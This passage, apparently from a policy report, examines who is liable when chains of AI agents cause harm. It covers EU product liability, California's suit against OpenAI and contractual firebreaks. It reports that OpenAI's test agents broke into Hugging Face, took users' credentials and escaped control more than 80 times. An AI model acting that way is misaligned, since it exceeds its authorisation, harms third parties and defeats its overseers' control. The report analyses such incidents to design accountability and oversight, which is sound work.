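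The model's identity can also determine whether the Act applies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the Act's exemption for models made solely for scientific research. OpenAI could try to claim this exemption for the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, but its argument would be much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

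### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects, whether or not they were careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products.

The retailer cannot use the new directive to recover its $48,000. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death or injury, damaged property, or lost data. It excludes property and data used professionally. The retailer would have to rely on its contracts or on national law, which the directive leaves in place.

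The directive could help a household in a similar case. Suppose vendor A sells an agent that tidies up personal files. A parent asks it to delete duplicates, and it asks vendor B's agent which folders are duplicates. Rowan wrongly lists the only copy of the family's photos, and vendor A's agent deletes them. The parent's claim could proceed as follows:

1. The parent sues vendor A alone. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components, including some connected digital services, if it authorised the connection.
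2. The parent presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court orders vendor A to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If vendor A fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the parent shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the loss.
4. If the loss is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
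5. Vendor A can try to rebut these presumptions.
6. If vendor A has to pay, it can try to recover the money from other companies liable for the same loss.

The parent doesn't have to identify Rowan. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parent can ask the court to presume a defect, causation or both after showing that they are likely. Vendor A can't avoid liability by pointing to another company's mistake, a contract term that limits the parent's rights, or an update within Vendor A's control that introduced the defect after the sale.

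Tracing matters more when the companies divide the compensation between themselves. Vendor B has a defence if the defect in vendor A's product came from that product's design or vendor A's instructions. If vendor A's harness had sent only half the file list, vendor B could use a hash of what it received to help prove this. The two companies may have agreed that vendor A will not seek repayment from vendor B, which the directive allows if vendor B was a small enough business when it first marketed its software.

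The chain could still cause trouble for the parent at step 1, because if vendor A's agent found vendor B by itself, vendor A could argue that it never authorised the connection. Srinivasan raised the same objection to the older component rules. A good reply is that a company that designs an agent to choose its own sub-agents has consented to the agent's choices, but the directive does not explicitly settle this.

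The duty to disclose may also not help if vendor A never kept a log, because the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The parent could still rely on the presumptions for obvious malfunctions or excessive difficulty, and vendor A would have little evidence to rebut them. Companies therefore have a reason to keep records that could clear them.

Vendor A could keep its logs for six months, the AI Act's minimum, and have none left when the parent sues. The parent has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. The outer limit is usually ten years from when the product was placed on the market.

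### US suits and reporting duties

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI, much as Nguyen and colleagues do.

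The introduction to California's complaint against OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face hack to "experimental versions" of the company's models without dividing the blame among them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. California doesn't need to divide the blame among the models to seek those orders. But it does need evidence of how the models behaved and what OpenAI knew about that behavior, because its case depends on foreseeability.

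None of these allegations has been proved. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the intrusion.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harms it links to ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the ten counts. Florida, too, knew which company to sue. Neither case shows what a US court would do if the harm involved a chain of five companies and each blamed another. The retailer would probably rely on its contracts, since US courts often reject product liability claims for purely financial losses.

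Reporting duties would not help the retailer much either. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. A $48,000 fraud is far below the law's threshold. The duty also falls on the model's developer, and Rowan's developer does not know that the verdict did any harm.

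### Who can make a vendor open its logs

METR's investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Courts and public authorities can demand more, but each has limits.

| Who asks | What they can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer suing under the EU directive | Relevant evidence the defendant holds | Does not reach companies outside the lawsuit |
| EU AI Office | Access to systems, explanations and copies of records | Mostly limited to systems whose provider also made the model, and to very large platforms |
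| National authorities in the EU | Information about most other AI systems | Each works mainly within its own country |
| US state attorney general | Documents and answers, by subpoena | A company may answer narrowly, and enforcement takes time |
| Business customer | Whatever its contract allows | Usually no contract with companies further down the chain |

The European Commission's AI Office gained much of its power from the July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act. It can order a company to keep data, inspect premises in the EU, and question staff. If a company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income. If the Act applies, these powers suit a case like OpenAI's, where one company made both the models and the agents.

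In the invoice case, the purchasing agent comes from vendor A and its model from another developer. National authorities would therefore supervise the agents and the Commission the general-purpose models, so an inquiry could be as fragmented as the records. An authority might not open one at all, because the Act sets few requirements for the invoice agents that could have been breached.

The retailer also could not count on using the AI Office's file in its own lawsuit, because information the Office collects with these powers is only for enforcing the Act. But the Office publishes its decisions, including the companies' names and the main findings, which might at least tell a victim whom to sue.

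US litigants can subpoena companies they have not sued, so the retailer could demand vendor C's records once it knew that vendor C existed. A subpoena may not produce useful records, though. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. It did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nguyen and colleagues list further inquiries into the intrusion by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several other states. These bodies may eventually obtain more than METR did, but mostly about one vendor.

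### Contracts and liability firebreaks

Companies can avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance who pays. Tomašev and colleagues call for "liability firebreaks" in delegation chains, with stricter ones for irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database. A contract could create a firebreak by requiring the company at a chosen point in the chain either to accept liability for everything the agents below it do or to have its agent stop and ask a person for new authorization.

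If vendor B accepted liability for its checks, the retailer would need to prove only that vendor B had verified the invoice and that the invoice was false. Vendor B's signed verdict would prove the first point. With this firebreak, the retailer could be compensated without anyone first having to identify Rowan, reconstruct the chain or divide the blame.

This arrangement works only if vendor B can afford to pay. At an invented price of 10 cents per check, vendor B would need the fees from 480,000 checks to cover one $48,000 loss. It would probably insist on a cap on its liability or buy insurance, and the price of insurance would depend on how often its models make mistakes.

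Suppose Maple approves a false $48,000 invoice once in a million checks, and Rowan does so once in 100,000. The expected loss is then 4.8 cents per check by Maple and 48 cents per check by Rowan. Vendor B would lose money if the gateway sent more than about 12% of its checks to Rowan, even before counting its other costs. With a firebreak, the retailer would therefore not need to trace the model, but vendor B would have a strong reason to record which model it used.

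A firebreak binds only companies that have agreed to it. Hugging Face had no such agreement covering an attack by OpenAI's test agents, and neither did the users whose credentials the agents took. People and companies outside the contract still need a court, a regulator or a voluntary settlement.

Paying the retailer would not fix the fault. Vendor B would still need the input and the served model's name to tell whether it lay in vendor A's harness or in Rowan, and might also need the model's version to test a repair. The contract could require vendor B to investigate after every payout and share the result with the retailer.

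Some safeguards can prevent a repeat even if nobody knows which model acted. With the second kind of firebreak, the purchasing agent would wait to pay a new bank account until a person had called the supplier on a known phone number. That would probably have stopped this fraud whichever model made the mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions similarly protects its customers from deletions by any model or person.

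Tomašev and colleagues also want the agents themselves to question doubtful requests. They warn that each agent in a long chain may pass on a request that breaks no rule without considering whether it makes sense. A better checking agent might have noticed that the invoice had no account number and asked for the missing page. But Tomašev and colleagues also recommend "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks, meaning larger differences in authority between the agent that delegates and the one that does the work. They acknowledge that such differences can discourage subordinates from raising concerns. A retailer that wants the checking agent to object to doubtful requests should therefore test whether it does so when they come from an agent with more authority.

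These safeguards protect only the companies that adopt them. Other businesses rely on Rowan for the same kind of check, and most have no connection with the retailer or vendor B. If Rowan often overlooks changed account numbers, its developer could warn those businesses or correct the model, but only if someone tells it that Rowan gave the false verdict. If vendor B pays under a confidential settlement and never looks up which model was served, the developer may not find out.
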